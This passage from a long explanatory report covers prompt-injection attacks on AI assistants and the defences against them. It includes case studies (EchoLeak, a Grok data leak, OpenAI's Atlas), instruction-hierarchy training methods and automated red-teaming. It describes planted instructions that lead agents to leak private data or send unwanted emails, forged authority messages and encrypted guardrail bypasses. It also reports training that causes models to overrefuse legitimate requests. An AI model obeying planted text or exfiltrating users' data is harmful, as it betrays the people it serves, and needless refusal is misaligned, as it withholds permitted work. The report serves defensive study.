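| Summarise the message she has open | She reads a misleading summary | Low |
| Also search her whole mailbox | The summary includes private details, but only she sees it | Low |
| Also send messages that she has approved | Private details leave if she approves without reading carefully | Moderate |
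| Also send messages without asking | Private details reach a stranger and she doesn't notice | Critical |

Letting an assistant search the mailbox adds little danger while it can only talk to its user, but makes it much more dangerous to let the assistant send messages later. The vendor should therefore rate the combination of abilities. Simon Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025) notes that a dozen products had already suffered leaks of this kind.

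The number of possible victims also matters. If an injection works on 2% of mailboxes, an attacker who emails 5,000 people could still expect to get into 100 of them. Another injection might work half the time, but only from inside the victim's company. The first injection could easily be more urgent to fix, although its success rate is far below the threshold in OpenAI's bounty.

Vendors turn such judgements into ratings. Microsoft publishes a classification for flaws in AI systems and considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Many companies score flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10, the CVSS, but experts can disagree on the score. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was scored 9.3 by Microsoft and 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores were based on an attacker needing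 no account and no action from the victim.

### Choosing what to change

The vendor can also use the table of abilities to decide where to intervene. It can make the assistant ask before sending anything, though it cannot stop strangers from writing to the office manager. It can also reword the prompt, update a filter or retrain the model. These options differ in how quickly they take effect, how many products they protect and how long they last. The times below are rough because vendors seldom publish them.

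| Change | Speed | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording in the prompt | Hours | Products that use that prompt | Low: a new model or a later edit can undo it |
| Filter update | Hours to days | All traffic that passes through the filter | Low to moderate: attackers reword |
| Software change | Days to months | One product, whichever model it uses | High for the route it closes |
| Retraining | Weeks or longer | Every product that adopts the new version | Moderate: may stop new wordings too, but the next model needs the training again |

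A prompt is the easiest thing to change. When Grok posted extremist messages on X in July 2025, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in its system prompt, The Decoder reported. This was a configuration error, not an injection, but it shows roughly how quickly a prompt can be fixed. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, including the time xAI took to notice the problem, according to the company's statement in The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology*.

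New wording is easy to add, but it can fail or do harm. The warnings that McCauley and colleagues tested helped some models and not others. In Kariyappa and Suh's adaptive test, a general reminder to follow the instruction hierarchy helped Gemma, barely affected GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse.

Filters are nearly as quick to update, but OpenAI says they usually miss the most developed attacks, which read like ordinary business correspondence. To catch one, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

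A change to the surrounding software can avoid that problem by closing a sink. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from displaying links after learning that attackers could use links in its replies to carry data out. This fix works however persuasive the planted text is, because it doesn't depend on what the model decides. But it also removes links that users found useful, and it doesn't block any other way the assistant might leak data.

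Retraining is the only one of the four that changes how the model treats instructions. It needs examples, computing time and new tests of everything else the model does, so a vendor facing an urgent leak will usually want to close a sink first. In December 2025, OpenAI repaired Atlas by releasing a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it, after its automated attacker had found a new class of injections. Its engineers also used those attacks to find where to improve their monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's input.

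### EchoLeak and the Grok leak

Aim Security, a start-up, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw let an outsider take private data from a company's Copilot by emailing an employee. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Field Effect, 2025) dates the repairs to May. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

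Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. He put it down partly to novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Novelty can only be part of the reason. *Trust No AI* records an earlier leak in the same product, also through an email, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed in July. That attack needed the victim to click a link, but the repair took about as long. OpenAI was faster with a comparable leak in ChatGPT's research agent, which it learned of in June 2025 and fixed in early August.

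The security company Adversa AI reported the Grok leak to xAI on 3 June 2026, both directly and through xAI's bounty program on HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August, according to Cyber Security News. Adversa could still reproduce the leak on 19 August, eleven weeks after its report, and the press covered the story the next day. xAI had not publicly confirmed a fix when Gridinsoft published *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, which notes that this was a controlled demonstration, with no sign of a mass breach.

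Eleven weeks is not unusual. Microsoft had at best just begun its first attempt at a fix eleven weeks after Aim's report. The silence is more worrying, because the researchers could not tell whether anyone was working on a repair. xAI had also dismissed earlier reports of data leaks through prompt injection, closing them as "Informational" after weeks of questions, according to the researcher quoted in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* on Simon Willison's Weblog.

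### Getting the fix to everyone

A vendor that runs a product on its own servers can repair it for all users at once. OpenAI sent the retrained Atlas model to every user of the browser. Outsiders may not be able to see such changes. In July 2026, a researcher found that Grok's coding tool was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed, a problem unrelated to injection. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the uploads appeared to stop without anyone installing an update. According to CyberInsider, the company had changed a remote setting, and researchers pointed out that it could change the setting back at any time.

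Fixes spread less evenly among businesses that build their own products on a vendor's model. Vendors commonly offer dated versions, and a customer can pin one so that its product keeps using that version until the customer decides to switch. Customers have good reason to pin, because they have tested their prompts and tools on one version, and a retrained model may behave differently in ways unrelated to the patch. But the pinned version keeps its old weakness, so the most cautious customers may be running the least resistant model until the vendor retires it. In the meantime, the vendor can put a new filter in front of the old version, because requests still pass through the vendor's servers.

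Once a vendor has published a model's weights, it can release a better version, but it cannot recall or alter the copies that people have downloaded, or the modified models they have made from them. It also cannot filter traffic to those copies, because it doesn't see that traffic. An attacker can download the old version and practise on it in private indefinitely.

The people who run these copies have to protect them. Kariyappa and Suh's checks are useful because an operator can add them without retraining anything. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants instructions in the tool results of simulated agents. On this benchmark, either check reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma, whose weights are public, from 3.69% to zero, and Gemma completed as many ordinary tasks as before. Those attacks were not adaptive, though, so an operator should expect less protection against an attacker who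 can keep trying.

### Warning customers and competitors

Microsoft could have fixed EchoLeak without telling anyone. It published an advisory purely for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, and listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue the software industry uses to track vulnerabilities.

The catalogue suits installed software, because an administrator can look up the affected versions and check whether the company still runs one. The copy of the EchoLeak entry at GCVE (2025) is labelled "Exclusively Hosted Service" and has a dash in place of an affected version. Customers learn that a problem existed but have to take Microsoft's word that it is fixed. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) adds that many flaws in AI systems are probabilistic and do not fit older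 ideas of an attack, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

Other vendors often hear of a flaw when the public does. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish before it published, and Gruss hoped that vendors with similar weaknesses would then "wake up". Waiting protected Copilot's customers, but for five months a competitor with the same flaw could not learn from Aim's report. Adversa published while Grok was still leaking. Adversa's report gave users advice on what to avoid and other vendors something to test, but it also informed attackers. The other vendors had reason to test, since someone had already used the same method to bypass the safety rules of Google's Gemini, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

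Public trackers spread the news further. The OECD collects reports of actual and potential harm from AI, and its entry on the Grok leak, *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), lists the flaw as unpatched.

### Watching for it to come back

Vendors can save each reported attack and rerun it whenever they change the model, the prompt or the tools, just as programmers can keep a test that fails if a fixed bug returns. But an attacker can reword a request in countless ways, so a reworded version may succeed even if the saved attack still fails. Acceptance tests therefore need new variations as well as the original attack.

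Repairs to Copilot have repeatedly left attackers some other way to get data out of it. After the leaks of 2024 and early 2025, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in October 2025 that could let an attacker obtain information from Copilot, according to GCVE. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers described an attack that made Copilot send out a password from a user's inbox. The four flaws may have had different technical causes, and Copilot gained new features in the meantime.

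Saved tests cover only attacks that someone has reported, so vendors also have to watch how people use their products. OpenAI looks for signs of real attacks across its services, imitates the techniques it finds and trains its models against them.

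## Training a model to rank instructions by their source

To train a model against an attack, a vendor has to specify what the model should have done instead. The instruction hierarchy describes this only in general terms, and training requires a rule exact enough to score a reply. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI published such a rule in March 2026, along with training tasks based on it. Researchers had been trying to teach models to rank instructions by source since early 2024, and their difficulties help explain how OpenAI designed those tasks.

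### The rule

To apply the rule, start with *B*₀, the set of every reply the model could possibly give. Then take the roles in order of rank: system, developer, user, tool. For each role, find *C*ᵢ, the set of replies that would satisfy its instructions, and update the acceptable set:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise

In other words, the model keeps an instruction if some reply can satisfy it together with everything already accepted, and otherwise ignores it.

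Suppose a system message contains a four-digit PIN and forbids the model to reveal it, and the developer wants replies in English. A user then sends a message formatted like a configuration file, claiming that its settings replace the old ones and demanding a reply that includes the PIN.

| Role | Instruction | Can a reply satisfy this too? | Acceptable replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Never reveal the PIN | Yes | Any reply without the PIN |
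| Developer | Answer in English | Yes | English replies without the PIN |
| User | Include the PIN | No | English replies without the PIN |

The user's claim to be issuing settings has no effect, because the software assigns the role and the user cannot change it by writing in a different style. Under the rule, the model can decline to share the PIN and still help with anything else the user needs. If the user had wanted an invented PIN to test a form, the model should have supplied one, since that would not reveal the real one.

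Kariyappa and Suh's active set gives the same result here, but it compares instructions in pairs, so it can miss a conflict among three. Suppose the system message requires a reply of exactly two words, the developer requires the word "kiwi", and the user requires both "lemon" and "lime". Any two of these requirements are compatible, so the active set keeps all three, although no reply can meet them all. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, the model drops the user's requirement.

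Taken literally, however, the rule would make a model follow too many instructions in tool results. The office manager never told her assistant not to recommend desserts, and a summary can include both the Friday deadline and the caterer's dessert menu, so the assistant would follow the caterer's instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* prevents this by giving tool results no authority unless a higher-ranked party grants it.

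The rule also depends on the model correctly identifying which role each passage belongs to. Ye and colleagues found that models often infer the role from the passage's style, so training has to teach a model to rely on the role markers as well as to rank the roles.

### Learning to ignore the lower-ranked instruction

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of two kinds of lower-ranked instruction. An aligned instruction is consistent with the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction conflicts with them or is unrelated to them, as when the customer asks it about the equations of fluid flow. Classing unrelated requests as misaligned is stricter than the 2026 rule, under which the model could answer the physics question unless someone had forbidden it.

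To make aligned examples, the researchers had a model write a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They spread the parts over messages of different rank and trained the model to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned examples, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

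The researchers needed example replies that ignored instructions planted in the text. For tasks such as translation, they ran a model with an added warning to treat any instructions in the text as part of the text, and used GPT-4 to discard the runs where the injection still worked. They then trained the model on the remaining replies without the warning, so that it learned to act as if the warning were always there. For web browsing, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give its original answer despite them.

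The training had two stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the first, the model learned to make the example replies more probable. In the second, it produced its own replies and learned from a score that reflected human preferences. The resulting model was more robust on all the main tests, by up to 63%, than a model trained the same way without the hierarchy examples. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks the researchers had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system message instead of training the model on it worked much less well.

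The main drawback was some overrefusal, meaning the model refused legitimate requests because they resembled attacks. It did worse than before on harmless questions about its system message and on permitted requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues had also simplified the problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned, even one the user would want followed. They expected powerful attacks to keep working and planned to train against them more directly.

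### Separate channels for instructions and data

Two months earlier, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a simpler ranking with only two levels, the prompt and the data, to give language models something like the separation that protects databases from SQL injection. An application passes the prompt and the data to software called the front end, which joins them with reserved tokens. To prevent outsiders from inserting these tokens, the front end deletes anything in the data that matches one. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, in case removing one match creates another.

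The markers have no effect until the model learns what they mean. The researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took a public collection of tasks with good answers and left half of them unchanged. In the other half, if a task came with data to work on, they added an instruction from a different task to that data, sometimes with text that imitated the end of one exchange and the start of the next. The correct answer was always the answer to the original task. This required no human-written attacks, because any instruction placed in the data could serve as one.

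If *x* is the input with the planted instruction and *y*ᵍ is the good answer, training minimises

loss = −log *p*(*y*ᵍ | *x*)

which means making the good answer as probable as possible. The researchers applied the method to two small models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Some hand-written attacks had succeeded 96% of the time before training, and none succeeded more than 2% of the time afterwards. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed.

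Automated attacks succeeded more often. When a second language model wrote and revised the planted text, training cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. The strongest attack used the model's own weights to calculate the most effective changes to the text, and after training it still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The models had been trained on planted instructions chosen at random, which only partly protected them against text tailored to each task.

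### Training on the wrong answer as well

Chen and a partly different group of coauthors blamed some of this weakness on the training loss. A program that sorts pictures into ten categories has only ten possible answers, so raising the probability of the right one lowers the probability of the others. A language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can write *V*^*L* different replies of length *L*. Raising the probability of one good reply has little effect on most of the others, including the one the attacker wants.

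In *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), each training example therefore contains a bad answer, *y*ᵇ, as well as a good one. The bad answer is the reply to the planted instruction. Nobody has to write it, because the instruction comes from another task in the collection, which already has an answer. The model then learns to prefer the good answer by direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training models on people's preferences:

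loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*ᵍ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ᵍ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*ᵇ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ᵇ | *x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Without the frozen copy, models trained this way tend to produce incoherent text.

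On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the strongest automated attack succeeded 97% of the time before training, 45% after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. But in most of these tests, the attacker only had to make the reply begin with a particular word, and neither model was working as an agent.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found a serious fault when they applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in *Meta-SecAlign* and tested it on agent tasks. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agents, the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. In a conversation that opens with the developer's rules and continues with the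 user's request, that last instruction is the request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, a model trained with planted text only at the end returned an empty reply.

The researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data, so that the model could no longer identify them by position. They also replaced the good and bad answers, which an older OpenAI model had written, with replies that Llama had generated before the training. This made the model less likely to change its general style while learning to resist injections.

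| Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Varied positions only | 15.5% | 0% |
| Model's own answers only | 15.5% | 0% |
| Both changes (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Three of these versions have a perfect attack success rate, but all three are nearly useless as agents. Neither change was enough by itself. The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this model. Before the training, it often failed to make a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop, and the researchers don't know why the training fixed this. Three other models, from Alibaba and Meta, lost one to two percentage points on ordinary tasks, while attacks on them succeeded much less often.

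Meta-SecAlign also seems to teach a model to work with text that contains commands, not just to ignore the commands. When asked to rephrase sentences that contained commands, Llama did so correctly 19.8% of the time before training and 78.9% afterwards. Before training, it often tried to carry out the commands instead.

The attack that uses the model's weights still succeeded 47.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 53.8% against SecAlign. The method also depends on the application to label trusted and untrusted text correctly, and the model treats everything labeled untrusted only as data. A developer who wanted an agent to follow a README file would have to give the file a trusted role, and the agent would then be unprotected if someone had tampered with the file.

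*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to five levels of authority and weights the loss by the severity of the violation. A tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules therefore counts more than a conflict lower in the hierarchy.

### Marking every token with its role

In all these methods, only a few tokens mark where a message begins and ends. In a long document, the nearest marker may be thousands of tokens away from a planted instruction, and the marker's influence may fade. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead encodes the message's role in every token.

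A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Wu and colleagues add a second vector that depends only on the role:

input vector = token vector + role vector

The four role vectors represent system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. The word "send" therefore enters the model as different numbers in an email than in a system message, and an outsider cannot change this by imitating a marker. The model learns the role vectors during fine-tuning, together with its other weights, by making good answers more probable. They add only 4,096 numbers each to Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights.

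Wu and colleagues trained models with and without role vectors on the same data. The vectors raised average robustness by up to 15.75 percentage points on a test of indirect injection, and by up to 18.68 points on a broader test that included direct injection and attempts to extract the system message. They also found that models trained on injections at the end of the data did much worse when planted text appeared at the beginning as well. This was an early sign of the shortcut that later disabled SecAlign's agents.

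All of these tests used conversations with a single reply, so they don't show how role vectors would perform in an agent that makes twenty tool calls. Every token in a role also receives the same vector, whatever the token means in context. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds trainable components so that a role's effect can vary from token to token. ASIDE, the architecture that Zverev and colleagues proposed, has a similar purpose. To adopt such a design, a vendor has to change the model's code as well as retrain the model.

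### Simple tasks and an attacker that revises

As He and colleagues point out, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign all train on injections made from templates or designed by hand. For IH-Challenge, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with attacks written against the current version of the model during training. OpenAI describes three ways such training can go wrong. The model may rank the instructions correctly but fail because they are too complicated. Another model acting as judge may give the wrong score. The model being trained may also find a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

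Guo and colleagues therefore kept the tasks simple. Each has a higher-ranked instruction, a blank slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program, the grader, that checks the reply. The instruction might be to answer in valid JSON (a common data format), to include the word "kiwi" or to keep a PIN secret. Some tasks combine two to six such requirements. Others ask the model to find a detail in the lower-ranked message, such as the last city mentioned, and report it in a strict format. Because the tasks are easy, a model that fails one has probably mishandled the conflict between instructions. The tasks also had to stay simple under attack, since an attacker could otherwise make the model fail by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words.

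The graders are programs, which avoid mistakes that a judging model can make. In one case, the system message specified one of three labels in lower case, and a developer message specified a capital letter. The model correctly answered in lower case, but the judging model scored the attack as a success. A program that compares the reply with the permitted labels would not make this error. The grader can also be written before the attack, because the correct result depends only on the higher-ranked instruction. A language model drafted the tasks and graders, and the researchers tested each grader on sample replies before a final review by hand.

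During training, a second model with no safety guardrails, the attacker, reads the higher-ranked instruction and fills the empty space with a message designed to make the first model break it. The attacker tries the message out, and the grader reports whether it worked. The attacker then revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The first model answers the final version several times, and training makes the replies that passed more probable. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because they have to work on an improving model. The researchers mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve the first model's other abilities.

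This scheme alone would reward a model for refusing whenever it saw the word "PIN". In a fourth group of tasks, the attacker therefore rewords a harmless request, such as one for a dummy PIN to test a form, so that it looks forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model learned to refuse too much. Its average score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, while its average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%.

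### How far the training carried over

Applying this training to GPT-5-Mini produced GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so the model failed about 63% less often.

Some of those tests used familiar tasks with attacks held out from training. In one class of attack, the attacker forges a system message to claim authority, much like the user who wanted the PIN. GPT-5-Mini-R resisted this impersonation considerably better than GPT-5-Mini. That is encouraging, because the appearance of authority misled the models that Ye and colleagues studied. However, the attacker in training could invent its own strategies, so the model may already have been trained on similar forgeries.

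Other tests used tasks unlike those in training, and most of them needed a judging model because no simple program could grade the replies. These are some of the results, as the share of cases in which the model behaved correctly:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| User tries to get an answer that a tutor's system message withholds | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
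| Developer message against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer message | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes injections | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The model learned to rank both the system and the developer above the user, but it became no better at ranking the system above the developer. Guo and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the model has more trouble overruling a developer because developers are usually businesses with legitimate instructions, while users provided most of the hostile text it had seen. When the developer's instructions conflicted with the vendor's own rules, the model still followed the developer about one time in seven, a failure rate that can't be seen in the average across 16 tests.

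After this training, GPT-5-Mini-R passed every case in OpenAI's own injection test but gained only three percentage points on the public benchmark. OpenAI's test contains attacks like one the company had demonstrated against an older version of its Atlas browser. Because the model got a perfect score, that test can no longer measure progress.

The training also made the model better at following a safety policy written in its system message, because it followed the system message more reliably overall, though the tasks did not directly target safety. With such a policy in place, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% with GPT-5-Mini to 0.7% with GPT-5-Mini-R. But the training slightly worsened ordinary conversation, and human attackers who could revise their attempts still sometimes succeeded, even when a second model checked the replies.

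### Changing the model's calculations instead of its weights

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to strengthen the hierarchy without training. The method, V-Steer, alters some of the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt.

A language model contains many attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens. For each earlier token *t*, a head computes a weight *a*ₜ, which sets how much to use that token, and a value vector *v*ₜ, which holds what the token contributes. The head's output is their weighted sum:

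output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

The software stores the value vectors so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. V-Steer edits these stored vectors once, before the reply begins. For each head, it first estimates how much the system instruction and the conflicting user instruction each contribute, through that head, to the model's choice of its first token. In the heads where the user's instruction contributes more, it multiplies the values for the system instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's by 0.25. The model then generates its reply as usual, about 1% more slowly.

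Editing all the heads instead of only the chosen ones worked slightly better on simple conflicts. But the model broke down into repetitive text 14 times as often, though in only 0.29% of replies.

When instructions conflicted, for example over whether to answer in English or French, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system instruction less than 18% of the time. With a sentence in the system message stressing that the model must always obey, they did so at most 32% of the time. With V-Steer, they did so 70% to 92% of the time.

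The comparison with training is closer. On IHEval, which covers a wider range of conflicts, Qwen2.5 32B scored 42.8% with no defence, 65.2% after a recent form of hierarchy training, and 65.6% with V-Steer and a reminder in the prompt. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 41.8% with training and 37.0% with V-Steer and the reminder. Training was also ahead on safety conflicts, where the best of the trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B passed 85.5% and the best combination of steering and prompting passed 75.4%.

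V-Steer can also lower a model's scores when the system and user instructions agree. Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell by only 2 percentage points, but its scores on two kinds of safety task fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points. A cruder version, which boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%, because the suppressed message contained the question. With weaker suppression, the knowledge score was 64.2%, and the model still followed the system message in 60.6% of simple conflicts, up from 6.8%.

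People who run a model with published weights could use this method when they cannot afford to retrain the model, because the method needs access only to the model's internal values. It suits conflicts between a known rule in the system message and a user's request. An injection in an email is harder to handle, since the software must first work out which words to suppress. In the office manager's case, it would have to find and suppress the caterer's line about desserts without suppressing the Friday deadline.

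## Finding new failures and training on them

Training protects a model best against attacks like those in its training data. StruQ and SecAlign trained models on planted instructions taken from other tasks, and attackers who tailored their text to the target succeeded far more often than those who used standard wording. To train a model on tailored attacks, a vendor must first find them, preferably before outsiders do.

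Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures. People are good at it but slow, and training needs thousands of examples, so vendors have built automated attackers, usually language models. They then train new models on the attacks that succeed, a method called adversarial training.

### The loop

Suppose a vendor wants to harden the model behind the office manager's assistant. It builds a sandbox, a closed copy of the mail program with invented messages and no connection to real people. It chooses a task for the user, such as summarising the caterer's email, and a task for the attacker, such as forwarding the contact list to a stranger. The work then goes round in four steps:

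1. The attacker writes some text, and the software plants it in the caterer's email.
2. The assistant works on the user's task, and a program checks what it did.
3. If the assistant forwarded the contacts, the vendor saves the planted text along with the two tasks.
4. When it has enough saved attacks, the vendor retrains the model on them and sets the attacker to work on the new version.

The retraining can use either of the methods that Wallace and colleagues combined. In supervised fine-tuning, the assistant learns to copy what it did with a clean version of the email. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task with the contaminated email and learns from its score.

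### Scoring the defender

The score has to reflect both things the user wants. He and colleagues write it as a product:

reward = *U* × (1 − *A*)

*U* is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 if it didn't. *A* is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task and 0 if it didn't.

| What the assistant does | *U* | *A* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the email and ignores the planted text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
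| Summarises the email and forwards the contacts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stops when it notices something suspicious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forwards the contacts and writes no summary | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that abandoned every task would never earn this reward. Training also includes ordinary tasks with no attack, for which the reward is *U*.

To learn from such a coarse score, the agent tries the same task several times, and the software compares the attempts:

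advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of six attempts earn the reward, those two each have an advantage of about 1.4 and the other four each have about −0.7. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. If all six attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task. An attacking model can learn the same way, with *A* as its reward.

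### Google's training of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of such a programme at a large vendor. It describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0 and used the results to train Gemini 2.5.

Researchers first invented a wide variety of conversations in which Gemini used tools, such as email or a calendar, and had access to made-up private details. Automated attackers then searched for text that would make Gemini send those details out. A real attacker cannot read a stranger's mailbox in advance, so the planted text had to work across many conversations, including some that the search had not used. Another program then used the first successful attacks to generate many thousands more.

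Each attack also needed a correct response for the model to learn from. The researchers ran Gemini with an added warning about private information and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A second model, which did not see the planted text, compared each response with the user's request, and the researchers discarded any response that the request did not justify. Training on Gemini's own responses limits other changes in its behaviour, as with Meta-SecAlign. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example responses.

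The training included some tools, such as email, and left out others, such as calendar, to test whether its effects would carry over to tools the model hadn't trained on. The table shows the highest success rate that any of three automated attackers reached against each model, with no safeguards outside the model. Two of the attackers wrote ordinary language, and the third assembled strings of seemingly random tokens.

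| Tool and attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, language attacker A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, language attacker B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, random-token attacker | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, language attacker A | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, language attacker B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, random-token attacker | 98.6% | 0% |

The rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, but most of that drop came from the random-token attacker. Attacks in ordinary language still worked about half the time or more in three of the four cases, and language attacker A's success rate barely fell on the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have made it easier to persuade. They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and sometimes found that a model better at following instructions was also easier to attack. Gemini 2.5 differed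 from its predecessor in many ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the adversarial training.

Shi and colleagues first ran an easier test on Gemini 2.5, using 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the later tests, in which attackers targeted Gemini 2.5 itself, they would have thought the model more robust than it was.

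Combining the training with the warning, placed at the end of the model's input, cut language attacker A's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning alone had held the same attacker to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the training seems to have contributed little in this case. The warning also tells the model not to expose any private information, which is awkward for a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent.

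### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's December 2025 update to its Atlas browser resulted from a similar search. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find injections that work on a browser agent. Before committing to an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model can then revise and retest the draft several times.

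That record is more informative than a pass or a fail, and outsiders never get it. OpenAI is counting on this advantage and its computing power to find attacks before criminals do.

According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers had produced simple failures, such as a particular phrase in the reply or one unwanted tool call. The Atlas attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

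The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attackers and prioritizes the attacks that currently work. However, it published no success rates for Atlas before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retraining helped.

### GPT-Red

Seven months later, OpenAI did publish figures for a much larger effort. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text.

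The main change was self-play, in which GPT-Red trained at the same time as a varied group of defending models. Each simulated setting specified what the attacker could control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as a success. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing valid failures, and the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, attacks that had worked stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new ones.

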